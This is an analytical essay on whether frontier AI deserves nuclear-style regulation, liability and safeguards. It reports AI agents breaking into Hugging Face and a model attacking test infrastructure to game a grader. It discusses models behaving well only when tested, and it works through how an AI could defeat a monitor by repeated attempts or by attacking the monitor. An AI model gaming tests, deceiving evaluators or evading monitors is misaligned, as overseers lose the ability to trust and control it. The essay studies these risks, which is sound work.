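*Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) set out much of this argument two years before the break-in. Kolt thinks AI could cause disasters that nobody predicts, because models can suddenly gain new abilities as they grow, and those abilities can bring new harms. He cites researchers who used a drug-discovery system to look for poisons. In under six hours, it designed the nerve agent VX and many other known chemical weapons. He expects the danger to grow because more capable systems are not always more trustworthy, and people are using them for more important tasks.

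Some of the harms that worry Kolt would build up without any single accident. Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, banned answers written by ChatGPT because they looked reliable, were often wrong and were too numerous for the site to check. Enough wrong answers can ruin a forum, even if each one is only a nuisance. Kolt fears that AI systems that interact with millions of people could distort politics in a similar way. Little of this diffuse harm would fall on the companies, so he doubts that market forces will make them install adequate safeguards.

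### Making companies pay for the harm

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) asks the narrower question of who should pay when a model does damage. Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, wrote the essay in late July, after Reuters reported that OpenAI had taken nearly a week to realize it was responsible for the breach. He concedes that the known data losses were fairly harmless, but he finds it easy to imagine worse targets. He also mentions a model that tried to break into the testing systems of the UK's AI Security Institute to find the answers to an impossible test, and state-sponsored hackers who used Anthropic's model Claude to try to compromise American government systems.

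In most American claims for accidental harm, the victim has to show negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Porcaro compares advanced AI with blasting and with handling nuclear waste, where a serious danger remains even when everyone is careful. He relies on the AI companies' own statements that models are rapidly getting better at exploiting security flaws, and that guardrails will always be imperfect because the models are complex, unpredictable and open to any input. If they are right, some risk to digital infrastructure will remain whatever the companies do.

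Porcaro proposes making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly and severally liable for harm from testing or using it, so a victim could collect the whole sum from either. Courts would not have to work out from the latest research what careful AI development looks like. He also expects stiff financial penalties to produce better safeguards than voluntary meetings do.

Strict liability could change a company's decisions. Suppose a test of a model's hacking ability is worth $1 million to the company that runs it. Even with reasonable care, the model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of escaping and doing $2 billion of damage to other businesses. The expected damage is $2 million, so on average the test does more harm than good. Under negligence law, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing for an escape, so it runs the test. Under strict liability, it expects to pay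 $2 million, so it cancels the test unless it can make the test safer. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) sets out the general argument.

Now suppose an extra safeguard costs $300,000 and cuts the chance of an escape to a tenth. Under strict liability the company buys it, because the safeguard plus the remaining $200,000 in expected damage comes to half of what the test is worth. A court applying negligence law should find the company careless if it goes without such a cheap safeguard, but only if the court knows the safeguard exists, and in a new and fast-moving field the company is far more likely to know that than the court is.

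It also matters that the victims are third parties. Customers who understood the danger would pay $2 million less for the product, so the company would bear the cost without any lawsuit. Bystanders aren't buying the product, so they can't bargain for a lower price to reflect the risk.

Porcaro admits that his case "isn't a slam-dunk", because the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, not financial loss or stolen data. He thinks courts could extend it, especially where a cyberattack leads to physical harm, and that state legislatures could adopt the rule. But the third Restatement requires a highly significant risk of *physical* harm. An attack that contaminated a town's water would easily meet that requirement, but copying a million medical records would not.

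The common-usage rule, which Porcaro does not discuss, is another obstacle. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release, and a court could decide that running an AI model is now as common as driving. As in the Spokane chlorine case, much would depend on how the activity is described. A claimant would do better to describe it as testing an advanced model's hacking ability, which few organizations do.

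Porcaro accepts that his proposal may look modest, since it does nothing about existential risk or the use of AI in war. It also sets no requirements for companies to meet before they release a model, and relies instead on their fear of a large liability bill.

### Safeguards before release

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned after three and a half years and wants AI companies to change how they operate. He explained why he left in *The Atlantic* in October 2026. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI works by trial and error, finding problems and then improving its guardrails. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which are growing as the systems become more capable. Trial and error is a sensible way to fix a chatbot that gives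 rude answers, because each error does little harm, but it is not a sensible way to make a reactor safe, because a single error could cause a meltdown.

Robinson wants AI companies to copy the nuclear and aviation industries. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", which is defence in depth aimed mainly at human error. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do."

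Layered safeguards for a test of a model's hacking ability might include computers with no internet connection, no working passwords for outside systems, a monitor that watches what the model does, and a person who can stop the test. If the lack of an internet connection were the only safeguard, one wrongly configured network could let the model reach the internet. The layers could also fail from a common cause, as at the chlorine works, because a monitor built on the same model as the one being tested might have the same blind spots.

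Nuclear operators also have to justify their plans in writing to an outside reviewer. In Britain, an operator must satisfy the regulator with a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough, before the reactor starts up. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would have to show that its model was safe enough, instead of outsiders having to show that it was dangerous.

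An AI rule modelled on nuclear licensing would have to cover risky tests as well as releases. A reactor needs approval before it first runs, well before it sells any electricity. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a review tied to a product launch could have missed the danger.

In the October 2026 opinion piece *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj asks what AI companies could do without waiting for governments, though he considers regulation essential. He describes the largest companies as hostages of one another. If one pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel they have to follow, and if one deploys a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, the others may treat that as permission. He wants them to act before they lose their credibility and end up in court, and he cites the nuclear industry as an example of successful self-regulation.

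After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies feared that another accident at any plant could close them all, so in 1979 they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It sends teams that include engineers from other companies to inspect and grade each plant. Chief executives hear one another's grades, and the industry's insurer uses them in setting premiums. Joseph Rees describes this history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Peer pressure had limits. The institute criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

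AI companies would probably find self-regulation harder than the American nuclear industry did. Most nuclear operators of the time were local monopolies, so they could share safety methods without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a company that delays a model for safety reasons may lose business to competitors that don't.

Even so, some people inside the industry want it to slow down. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Pachocki calls racing ahead at all costs absurd, given the stakes. But he also says that society will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents. Delay could therefore make people less safe in some ways. Nuclear power differs in this respect, because postponing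 one reactor does not leave anyone more exposed to the others.

Kolt proposes five principles to help regulators prepare for rare disasters: anticipation, diversification, scalability, experimentation and recalibrating risk. He thinks proposals such as the EU's AI Act concentrated on immediate harms instead.

### How well the premises hold up

Current systems already support the premise that AI puts third parties at risk. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and Bhardwaj mentions an AI that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia. The ultra-hazard argument is weaker for harms that fall on people who chose to use the product, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot.

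Only a few companies can build the most capable models, but many more people can run them, especially when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough hardware run it. No AI regulator could know where every copy of a published model is, as a nuclear regulator does with reactors.

The incidents of 2026 give less support to the premise that a serious risk remains even with reasonable care. Porcaro calls the OpenAI case "a perfect example", but he also says that the company tested the model with few safeguards. Such an accident shows what can happen *without* reasonable care, and ordinary negligence law may be enough for it. In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, Robinson likewise blames the recent mistakes on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate". If the discipline he recommends would make AI companies safe,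 a court might decide that reasonable care can control the risks of frontier AI, as it can for the manufacture of chlorine bleach in the Indiana case.

The attempted break-in at the AI Security Institute is better evidence, because the institute's job is to test dangerous models. But an attempt does not show that careful safeguards fail. Some risk very probably remains today even with reasonable care, but nobody has shown how large it is.

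Whether AI counts as ultra-hazardous may also change with time. In 1938 the first Restatement classed flying as ultra-hazardous, because even a carefully built and carefully flown aeroplane might crash onto people below. Flying became far safer, and most American courts now apply negligence law to such crashes. AI could leave the class in the same way if safeguards improve faster than capabilities, though Robinson fears that capabilities will improve faster.

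The premise that AI's worst outcomes would be grave depends mostly on future systems, or on present ones doing things they have not yet done. Bhardwaj warns of an AI shutting down an electricity grid or a city's water supply, or misdiagnosing patients on a mass scale. Robinson worries about artificial minds that "could be smarter than we are". The judges in *Rylands* could look back on two catastrophic reservoir bursts. AI has caused no comparable disaster, so for now the case for severity has to rest on what models are capable of.

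The evidence on whether AI companies act cautiously is mixed. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes the split as the third time OpenAI had dismantled a safety structure, and notes that it came ahead of a planned stock-market listing. OpenAI calls it streamlining. There are also real signs of caution. OpenAI shelved a new model, Astra, when it failed internal safety tests, and Constantin reports that the company is tightening security and working more with outside testers. But even if its managers are sincere, a company that bears only part of the damage has too little reason to hold back.

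Finally, the fact that AI cannot be made fully safe is weak grounds for calling it ultra-hazardous, because driving cannot be made fully safe either. Road accidents kill around 40,000 people a year in the United States, including many pedestrians, and American courts still judge drivers by whether they were careless. Blasting and nuclear power differ from driving because a single accident can injure many people who had no part in the activity. The case for putting frontier AI in the same class as blasting and nuclear power therefore depends on both how severe its accidents could be and whether they would harm third parties. So far AI has caused real but small harm to third parties, and severe accidents remain a forecast.

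That weakness matters less for Porcaro's proposal than for Robinson's. The cost of strict liability depends on the harm done, so if break-ins stay minor, companies will pay little. Extra layers of safeguards and months of planning cost much the same whether or not the danger is real, so the case for them depends far more on how bad the worst outcome could be.

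## The case that the comparison overstates the risk

The opposing view is that AI is dangerous in roughly the way that electricity, cars and the internet are, and that society can manage it by similar means. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so the term does not imply that AI is harmless or unimportant.

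Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that a more capable model affects society only after a long chain of events. Developers have to build the model into products, organizations have to adopt those products, and people have to change how they work. They conclude that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. They therefore worry less about how fast capabilities grow and more about deployment, where individuals, companies and governments have many chances to step in. They think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system.

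The emphasis had shifted by November 2026, with Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) calling advanced AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and expecting its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which the 2025 essay had treated as a gradual trend. They still see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and when they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results. They continue to hold that the pace of AI's effects depends more on human and organizational change than on capability, so their case does not require AI to stay weak.

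### How AI differs from a reactor

A reactor core holds enough radioactive material to contaminate a region, and it keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. An AI model is a file of numbers that stores no energy or poison and does nothing unless someone runs it.

But software can release energy and poison that other people have stored. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran by changing how fast they spun. Computer code can therefore destroy machinery, but the claim that an AI will cause a disaster this way at a chemical works or a dam is still a forecast.

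Most ways a model could lead to a disaster also involve several further steps, each of which can fail. The drug-discovery system designed the nerve agent VX, but someone who wanted to use VX would still need the ingredients, the skill to make it and a way to release it. Suppose an attack has four independent steps, including the design, and the attacker has a 1-in-10 chance of completing each. The whole attack then has a 1-in-10,000 chance of success. An AI that made the design step certain would raise that to 1 in 1,000, so nearly every attempt would still fail.

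The result is very different if AI helps a little with every step. Raising each step's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3 makes the attack 81 times as likely to succeed, although no single step has become easy. Such help works like a common-cause failure, because one change weakens every barrier at once. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, goes further and sees no reason why AI could not do anything a person can, including managing other AIs. There might then be no person in the chain who could stop an attack. Both replies are forecasts about what AI will be able to do.

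Institutions are barriers too, because they are slow to trust AI with important decisions, often with good reason. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help to spot a case early. Narayanan and Kapoor had also studied about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

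Markets and regulators can also punish carelessness. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media turned out differently, because it is much harder to trace a harm to a recommendation algorithm than to a car.

Their evidence of slow adoption dates from 2025 or earlier and may be outdated. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of critical infrastructure in the United States, faster than people can guard against the risks.

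The incidents of 2026 are a more serious problem for the theory. No customer had adopted the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, so most of the steps that the theory places between a model and harm were missing. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, concede that they paid too little attention to the risks of development and testing and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now consider cyberattacks an urgent risk because agents can carry them out alone.

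They also find some support for their view in the same events. The misbehaviour became obvious while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks, and known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. This is a fair reading of what happened, but much of the case for treating AI as normal depends on a forecast that later failures will also start small and visible.

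The electricity comparison is mainly about AI's range of uses, most of which are harmless. Electricity kills people through shocks and fires, but regulators don't try to judge whether electricity itself is safe. They set rules for particular uses, such as wiring codes and standards for fuses and appliances. The history of electricity also suggests there will be time to write such rules for AI. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and change how people worked.

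However, governments that treat electricity as ordinary still license the nuclear reactors that generate some of it. They could likewise leave everyday uses of AI alone and license the training and testing of the most capable models. AI products also share weaknesses, because many of them run on the same few models. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point themselves, citing the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, but they use it to argue against concentrating AI in a few companies. These replies rest on facts about how governments regulate and how companies build AI products, while any claim about whether AI will spread as slowly as electricity did is a forecast.

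Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that danger depends more on how people use a model than on the model itself. A criminal planning a phishing attack, which tricks people into giving away passwords, might ask a model to summarize someone's social media posts and then to write a friendly email. Neither request is suspicious, and nothing in them shows whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences outside the model, in email filters and browser warnings or, for biological weapons, in checks on people who order dangerous materials.

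They were less worried about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They called a catastrophe of this kind "speculative" because its true probability might be zero. They argued that a system with bad judgment would fail at small jobs long before anyone gave it important ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly stole them, its owner would switch it off.

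The phishing example involves a criminal, but nobody asked the OpenAI agents to attack Hugging Face. They broke in to find out how the test would grade them. The danger came from the models' own behaviour and the weak controls around them. Outside defences can still help, since a company can use much the same security against a rogue agent as against a human hacker.

AI can help protect people from AI, whereas a second reactor cannot protect a town from the first. Software companies can use it to find weaknesses before attackers do and fix them. Google, for example, added language models to its tools for testing open-source software and became better at finding security problems. If governments restricted capable models, defenders might lose access to them while determined attackers trained their own.

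Defenders have to repair every serious flaw, while an attacker may need only one. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that automated tools for finding flaws tended to favour defenders. They now think it plausible that more capable agents will upset that balance. This is still a forecast, and they are not certain of it, but they consider the evidence strong enough to justify urgent action.

### Resilience instead of restriction

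If harm arises mainly from use and can start in many places, it makes sense to prepare for it wherever it might occur. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". In practice it means taking steps in advance to limit damage and aid recovery. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators left automated trading legal and introduced new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far too fast.

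A hospital with offline backups can restore its records whether the attacker was a criminal gang or an AI agent, so it can prepare without knowing how likely an AI attack is. This matters to Narayanan and Kapoor because they think estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis.

Restricting a technology is meant to make accidents rarer, while resilience is mostly meant to make them smaller. Making the largest accidents smaller is especially valuable when losses have a heavy tail. In the earlier Pareto example with an exponent of 0.8, lowering the cap on losses from a billion to a million cuts the average loss by about three-quarters, even though accidents are just as frequent.

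Many of the policies in *AI as Normal Technology*, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early warning systems, would help however AI develops. Others are riskier. For example, publishing model weights gives defenders wider access to AI but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend trying such policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

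"AI as Normal Technology" argues against most of what it calls nonproliferation, which includes licences to build powerful models, export controls and bans on publishing weights. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so governments would need increasing surveillance to enforce the limits. A society that relied on keeping AI in a few hands could also be unprepared if even one model's weights were stolen.

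Robinson's proposals for careful planning and redundant safeguards inside AI companies are compatible with all of this. For example, a company can isolate its tests from the internet while hospitals keep backups. The main conflict is over licences and open models.

Interest in resilience has grown quickly. In *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, Woollaston (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". But Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

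Resilience works only against losses that leave somebody able to recover. It can also shift the cost of safety onto potential victims, since the hospital, not the company whose agents might attack it, pays for the backups. Kapoor and Narayanan partly answer this by saying AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, although in 2025 they had worried that liability could discourage useful development.

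### The deaths from avoiding nuclear power

People who oppose tight restrictions on AI can also cite the history of nuclear power. *AI as Normal Technology* treats nuclear power, rather than nuclear weapons, as the right comparison for accidents with civilian AI, and it mentions the public backlash that held the nuclear industry back in many countries. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and smoke from coal plants kills people even when the plants run normally.

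Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares energy sources by deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, which is about what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
| --- | --- |
| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

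The nuclear figure assumes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, where the evacuation killed far more people than radiation did. Some estimates of Chernobyl's eventual toll are as high as 60,000, which would raise the nuclear rate to about 0.6, still well below gas. The coal figure is probably too low, because it comes from a 2007 study of European power stations with good pollution controls. The worldwide rate could be four to nine times higher. Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) still relies on the 2007 study.

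Averages like these can hide tail risk, as the hydropower figure shows. Hydropower accidents killed about 176,000 people between 1965 and 2021, and about 171,000 of them died when the Banqiao dam in China failed in 1975. Without that one failure, hydropower would look as safe as wind. Nuclear power might also have a far worse accident than any so far, but it would have to kill around 2.4 million people to bring nuclear power's death rate since 1965 up to coal's.

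In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) studied the effects of closing ten German reactors between 2011 and 2017, after the Fukushima accident. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about demand, weather, fuel prices and electricity production, and used it to predict each power station's hourly output with and without the closures. The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Coal replaced most of it, and gas and imports replaced some. From the extra pollution and published estimates of its health effects, they estimated that the closures caused more than 1,100 additional deaths a year. That is about 21 deaths for each terawatt-hour of lost nuclear power, close to the rate for coal in the table.

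The working paper estimated the total cost at about $12 billion a year, most of it from these deaths. In the published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion, so the earlier figures may be too high. They still conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

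The accident estimates for nuclear plants broadly support them. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues calculated an expected accident cost of $10 million per reactor-year, so closing ten reactors would avoid an expected $100 million a year. For safety alone to justify closures that cost €3 billion a year, core-damage accidents that happen once every 10,000 reactor-years would have to cost €3 trillion each on average, some 20 times as much as Fukushima. An accident that made a large city uninhabitable might cost €30 trillion, but about one core-damage accident in ten would have to be that bad, and none of the five so far has been nearly that bad.

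Defenders of Germany's nuclear phase-out say it sped up investment in renewables and so helped make clean power cheaper worldwide. On these grounds, *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* (2020) rejects the claim that the closures raised carbon emissions. It also treats the decision as a matter of how much risk people will accept, since no health system or insurer was ready for an accident like Chernobyl or Fukushima.

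Jarvis and colleagues anticipated the first objection by testing a scenario in which Germany, without the closures, produced 30 terawatt-hours less renewable electricity by 2017. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, reports that even allowing for faster growth in renewables, coal and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. However, a model of the German grid cannot capture the benefit of cheaper solar panels in other countries. *Nuclear phase-out* (2025) also notes that research on the German case relies mainly on simulations. The harm from coal smoke is well established, but the number of extra deaths is estimated by comparing what happened with a simulation of what would have happened without the closures.

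Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), cited by Jarvis and colleagues, found that after Japan shut down its reactors, electricity prices rose, people used less energy as a result, and more of them died in very cold weather.

In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) calculate a much larger figure: the United States could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths if nuclear power had kept growing after Three Mile Island. This estimate is far more speculative than the German one because they blame the accident for halting that growth, although American utilities had already cancelled dozens of reactors before 1979 because of disappointing demand and rising costs.

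The German study is good evidence that closing safe plants can kill people. It is weaker evidence against strict safety rules for AI, because those plants had become safe under licensing, inspection and defence in depth. Coal also had a known death toll, so researchers could estimate how many deaths replacing nuclear power with coal would cause.

The nearest equivalent for AI is probably human driving. Kapoor and colleagues criticize resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. If so, delaying these cars means more people die now. Many of the benefits hoped for from frontier models, such as new medicines, are still in the future. But Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI's effect on medicine depends on slow clinical trials as well as faster drug discovery. If they are right, holding back a new model for a few months of safety tests would probably delay few cures.

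## The case that the comparison understates the risk

A few months of safety tests help only if the tests can reveal the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think no test could reliably reveal it in a sufficiently capable AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they treat AI as a much harder engineering problem than nuclear power. In their view, comparing the two makes AI look safer than it is.

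Yudkowsky and Soares's book is about superintelligence, an AI that would outperform every human at almost every mental task, rather than the systems of 2025. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that their argument starts from how developers make AI models. Developers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well at its tasks, rather than designing its behaviour line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a model trained to succeed to act as if it has goals, much as a chess program acts as if it wants to win, but they doubt that those goals will be the ones its developers intended. Similarly, evolution favoured people who survived and had children, and those people turned out to crave ice cream. They argue that a superintelligence with goals that strange would have little use for people and would win any conflict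 with them. They conclude that if anyone builds one with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die.

According to Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people could learn to align a superintelligence with their intentions if they had enough attempts, but fear that a single failure would end the attempts. The book's chapter "A Cursed Problem" compares the task with three unforgiving kinds of engineering. Faults in a space probe often appear only after launch, a nuclear reaction can run away faster than people can respond, and computer security has to hold against an intelligent attacker who looks for unusual cases. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would present all these difficulties at once.

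### Only one launch

The Viking 1 probe landed on Mars in 1976. Its engineers knew nobody could repair it there, so they built it to accept new software by radio. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) describes how an update sent in November 1982 to protect the probe's ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The engineers never regained contact. Yudkowsky argues that a plan for correcting mistakes is no help if the mistake disables the means of correction. Plans to fix an AI after release have this weakness, because they depend on the AI continuing to accept changes.

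NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it should have entered orbit. The most likely cause was fuel and oxidizer vapour that leaked past a valve and built up in the pipes during the eleven-month flight. NASA understood the chemistry and physics well, but no test on Earth could reproduce eleven months of weightlessness.

Yudkowsky and Soares see a similar gap between the AI that developers can test and the AI that could kill everyone. They use "Before" for the period when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and "After" for the period when it would succeed if it tried. A passage from their website, which a participant quoted in the online discussion *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the problem to choosing a dictator. You could first make your co-worker Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses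 his power. But the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the real job, so his good behaviour there would be weak evidence of how he would treat a country whose army obeyed him.

These examples show that a gap between testing and use can be fatal, but not how often it will be. Viking 1 worked on Mars for six years before the bad update, and another participant in the discussion noted that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Whether an aligned AI would stay aligned After depends on how much the change in its situation matters to it, which we can't learn from a probe's failure.

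### What reactor engineers can rely on

The Soviet engineers who designed the Chernobyl reactor had a written theory of why it should not explode, and its operators had handbooks in the control room. Yudkowsky thinks AI companies have nothing as good. *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, on the book's website, points out that engineers can calculate roughly how powerful a nuclear bomb will be before they build it. Nobody can calculate a model's goals before training it, or read them off afterwards. Kraus notes that a person could stare at 500 billion numbers without learning what behaviour they encode. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, have made progress, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people may see a problem and still be unable to fix it.

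The contrast with Chernobyl is less sharp than Yudkowsky suggests. In *Respect the Unstable*, the printed version of a 1989 lecture to control engineers, Stein (2003) argues that the plant's operators did not appear to know the basic facts about controlling an unstable system, and that its designers may not have known them either. The designers relied on a written rule against running the reactor at low power, though they could have installed equipment to enforce it. A written theory gives little protection if operators don't act on it. Still, Soviet engineers could have applied known physics to make the reactor safer, while AI developers have no equivalent theory to apply.

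A reactor also doesn't model its operators or look for gaps in its safeguards. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that alignment research inherits the whole nuclear approach to safety, including defence in depth and explicit estimates of uncertainty, and has to add protection against an adversary. Nuclear plants already guard against human saboteurs, but with AI the adversary could be the system itself. An advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation, so Navaie warns that passing a test may itself be evidence of deception.

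Repeated tests of a valve at a chemical plant keep adding to the evidence that it works, because the valve behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present. If 80 of 100 AI models are safe, 10 are openly unsafe and 10 behave well only when someone is testing them, a test that catches every openly unsafe model will pass the other 90. The test is useful because it lowers the share of unsafe models from 20% to 11%, but the share of deceptive ones rises from 10% to 11%, and repeating the test will not lower it.

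Estimates of how often safeguards will fail are also less reliable when an adversary is trying to get past them. Suppose a monitor misses one in every 1,000 attempts to send data out of a company. An accidental fault that causes one attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting through. An AI that can make 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a clever one could do better by working out which kinds of attempt the monitor misses. However, this assumes that the AI can keep trying after it fails. If the company shuts it down after the first failed attempt, its chance stays at 1 in 1,000, unless it can work out what the monitor misses before making an attempt.

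After the Chernobyl explosion, the Soviet authorities could draw a circle around the plant and move people out of it. If a model copied itself to other computers, there would be no obvious area to evacuate. Copying also multiplies exposure. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that making one nuclear weapon in a laboratory does not let anyone deploy 100,000 copies a week later. If 100,000 copies of a model run for an hour, they accumulate as many operating hours as one copy would in more than eleven years. An action that a single copy would take about once in eleven years would then happen about once an hour across all the copies. Because the copies share the same weights, they also share any flaw in those weights and could all fail from a common cause.

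A developer can use the same arithmetic to find rare faults quickly by testing many copies at once, provided the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. AI also has some physical limits. A reader commenting on a review of the book at Understanding AI argued that an AI secretly using other people's computers would draw extra power and make them run hot, so somebody would eventually notice. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves rely on a physical limit when they call for a treaty under which governments would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips.

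AI also lacks the records and institutions that reactor and aircraft designers can use. Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie thinks nobody could sensibly set such a number for alignment, because there are no accident rates to calculate from, no well-defined list of ways to fail, and no guarantee that the systems will stay the same. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with so small a sample the true share could be as high as 28%, but even that would be low for a field that deals with catastrophic risks. The nuclear industry built its record partly by studying its accidents, which would be impossible after an AI accident that killed everyone.

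### Controlling what nobody can predict

Engineers can control some systems they cannot predict. In the Understanding AI comments, a reader quoted the pseudonymous writer Gwern on fusion reactors called tokamaks. The hot gas inside a tokamak is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but simple control systems hold it in place by reacting very quickly. Gwern argues that fast control can make up for poor prediction and weak interventions. The reader was answering someone who thought chaos would limit even a superintelligence. But if Gwern is right, people might also be able to control an AI whose reasoning they cannot follow.

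Stein gives the example of the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. It was so unstable that a small deviation from level flight would grow in proportion to e^(6t), where t is the time in seconds. The deviation would more than triple in a fifth of a second, which is about as long as a pilot takes to react. Flying it by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick on a fingertip. But its computers updated the controls 80 times a second, so the deviation could grow by only about 8% between updates. The X-29 completed 374 test flights without an accident.

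The X-29, an unstable aircraft, flew with thin margins. Stein's rule of thumb is that a control system should respond at least ten times as fast as the instability grows, and the X-29's responded a little under seven times as fast. He also stresses that controls of limited strength can keep an unstable system safe only while it stays close to normal conditions. A prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter crashed in 1989 because its control surfaces could not move fast enough to correct a growing oscillation. At Chernobyl, by Stein's rough estimate, the power surge grew at no more than a third of the X-29's rate, but the control rods still failed to stop it because they had too little effect and moved too slowly. Stein thinks an automatic shutdown that the operators could not switch off would have saved the plant.

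An AI company could meet similar conditions for many present risks. Kraus suggests using cheap, fast models to watch a more capable one for signs of malice, and a program could cut off an agent's internet access as soon as a monitor raised an alarm. Nobody would need to understand the agent's weights. But a hostile superintelligence, unlike the air around a plane, might study the system meant to control it. It could think thousands of times faster than a person, and it might attack the monitor first, leaving its operators in the position of the Viking engineers with no antenna. Fast, simple control is therefore a good answer to worries about today's agents, but a much weaker one for the systems the book describes.

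### Many chances to learn

An alignment researcher in the discussion of the book rejects the idea that everything depends on one attempt, and argues that if things end badly, it will be because people "had many shots and missed them all". Companies release a long series of models, each able to work alone for longer than the last, and people use them for increasingly important jobs. If models develop a tendency to scheme, the researcher expects it to show up in failures that grow over time, well before any model could kill everyone. Without such warnings, a whole series of models would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else.

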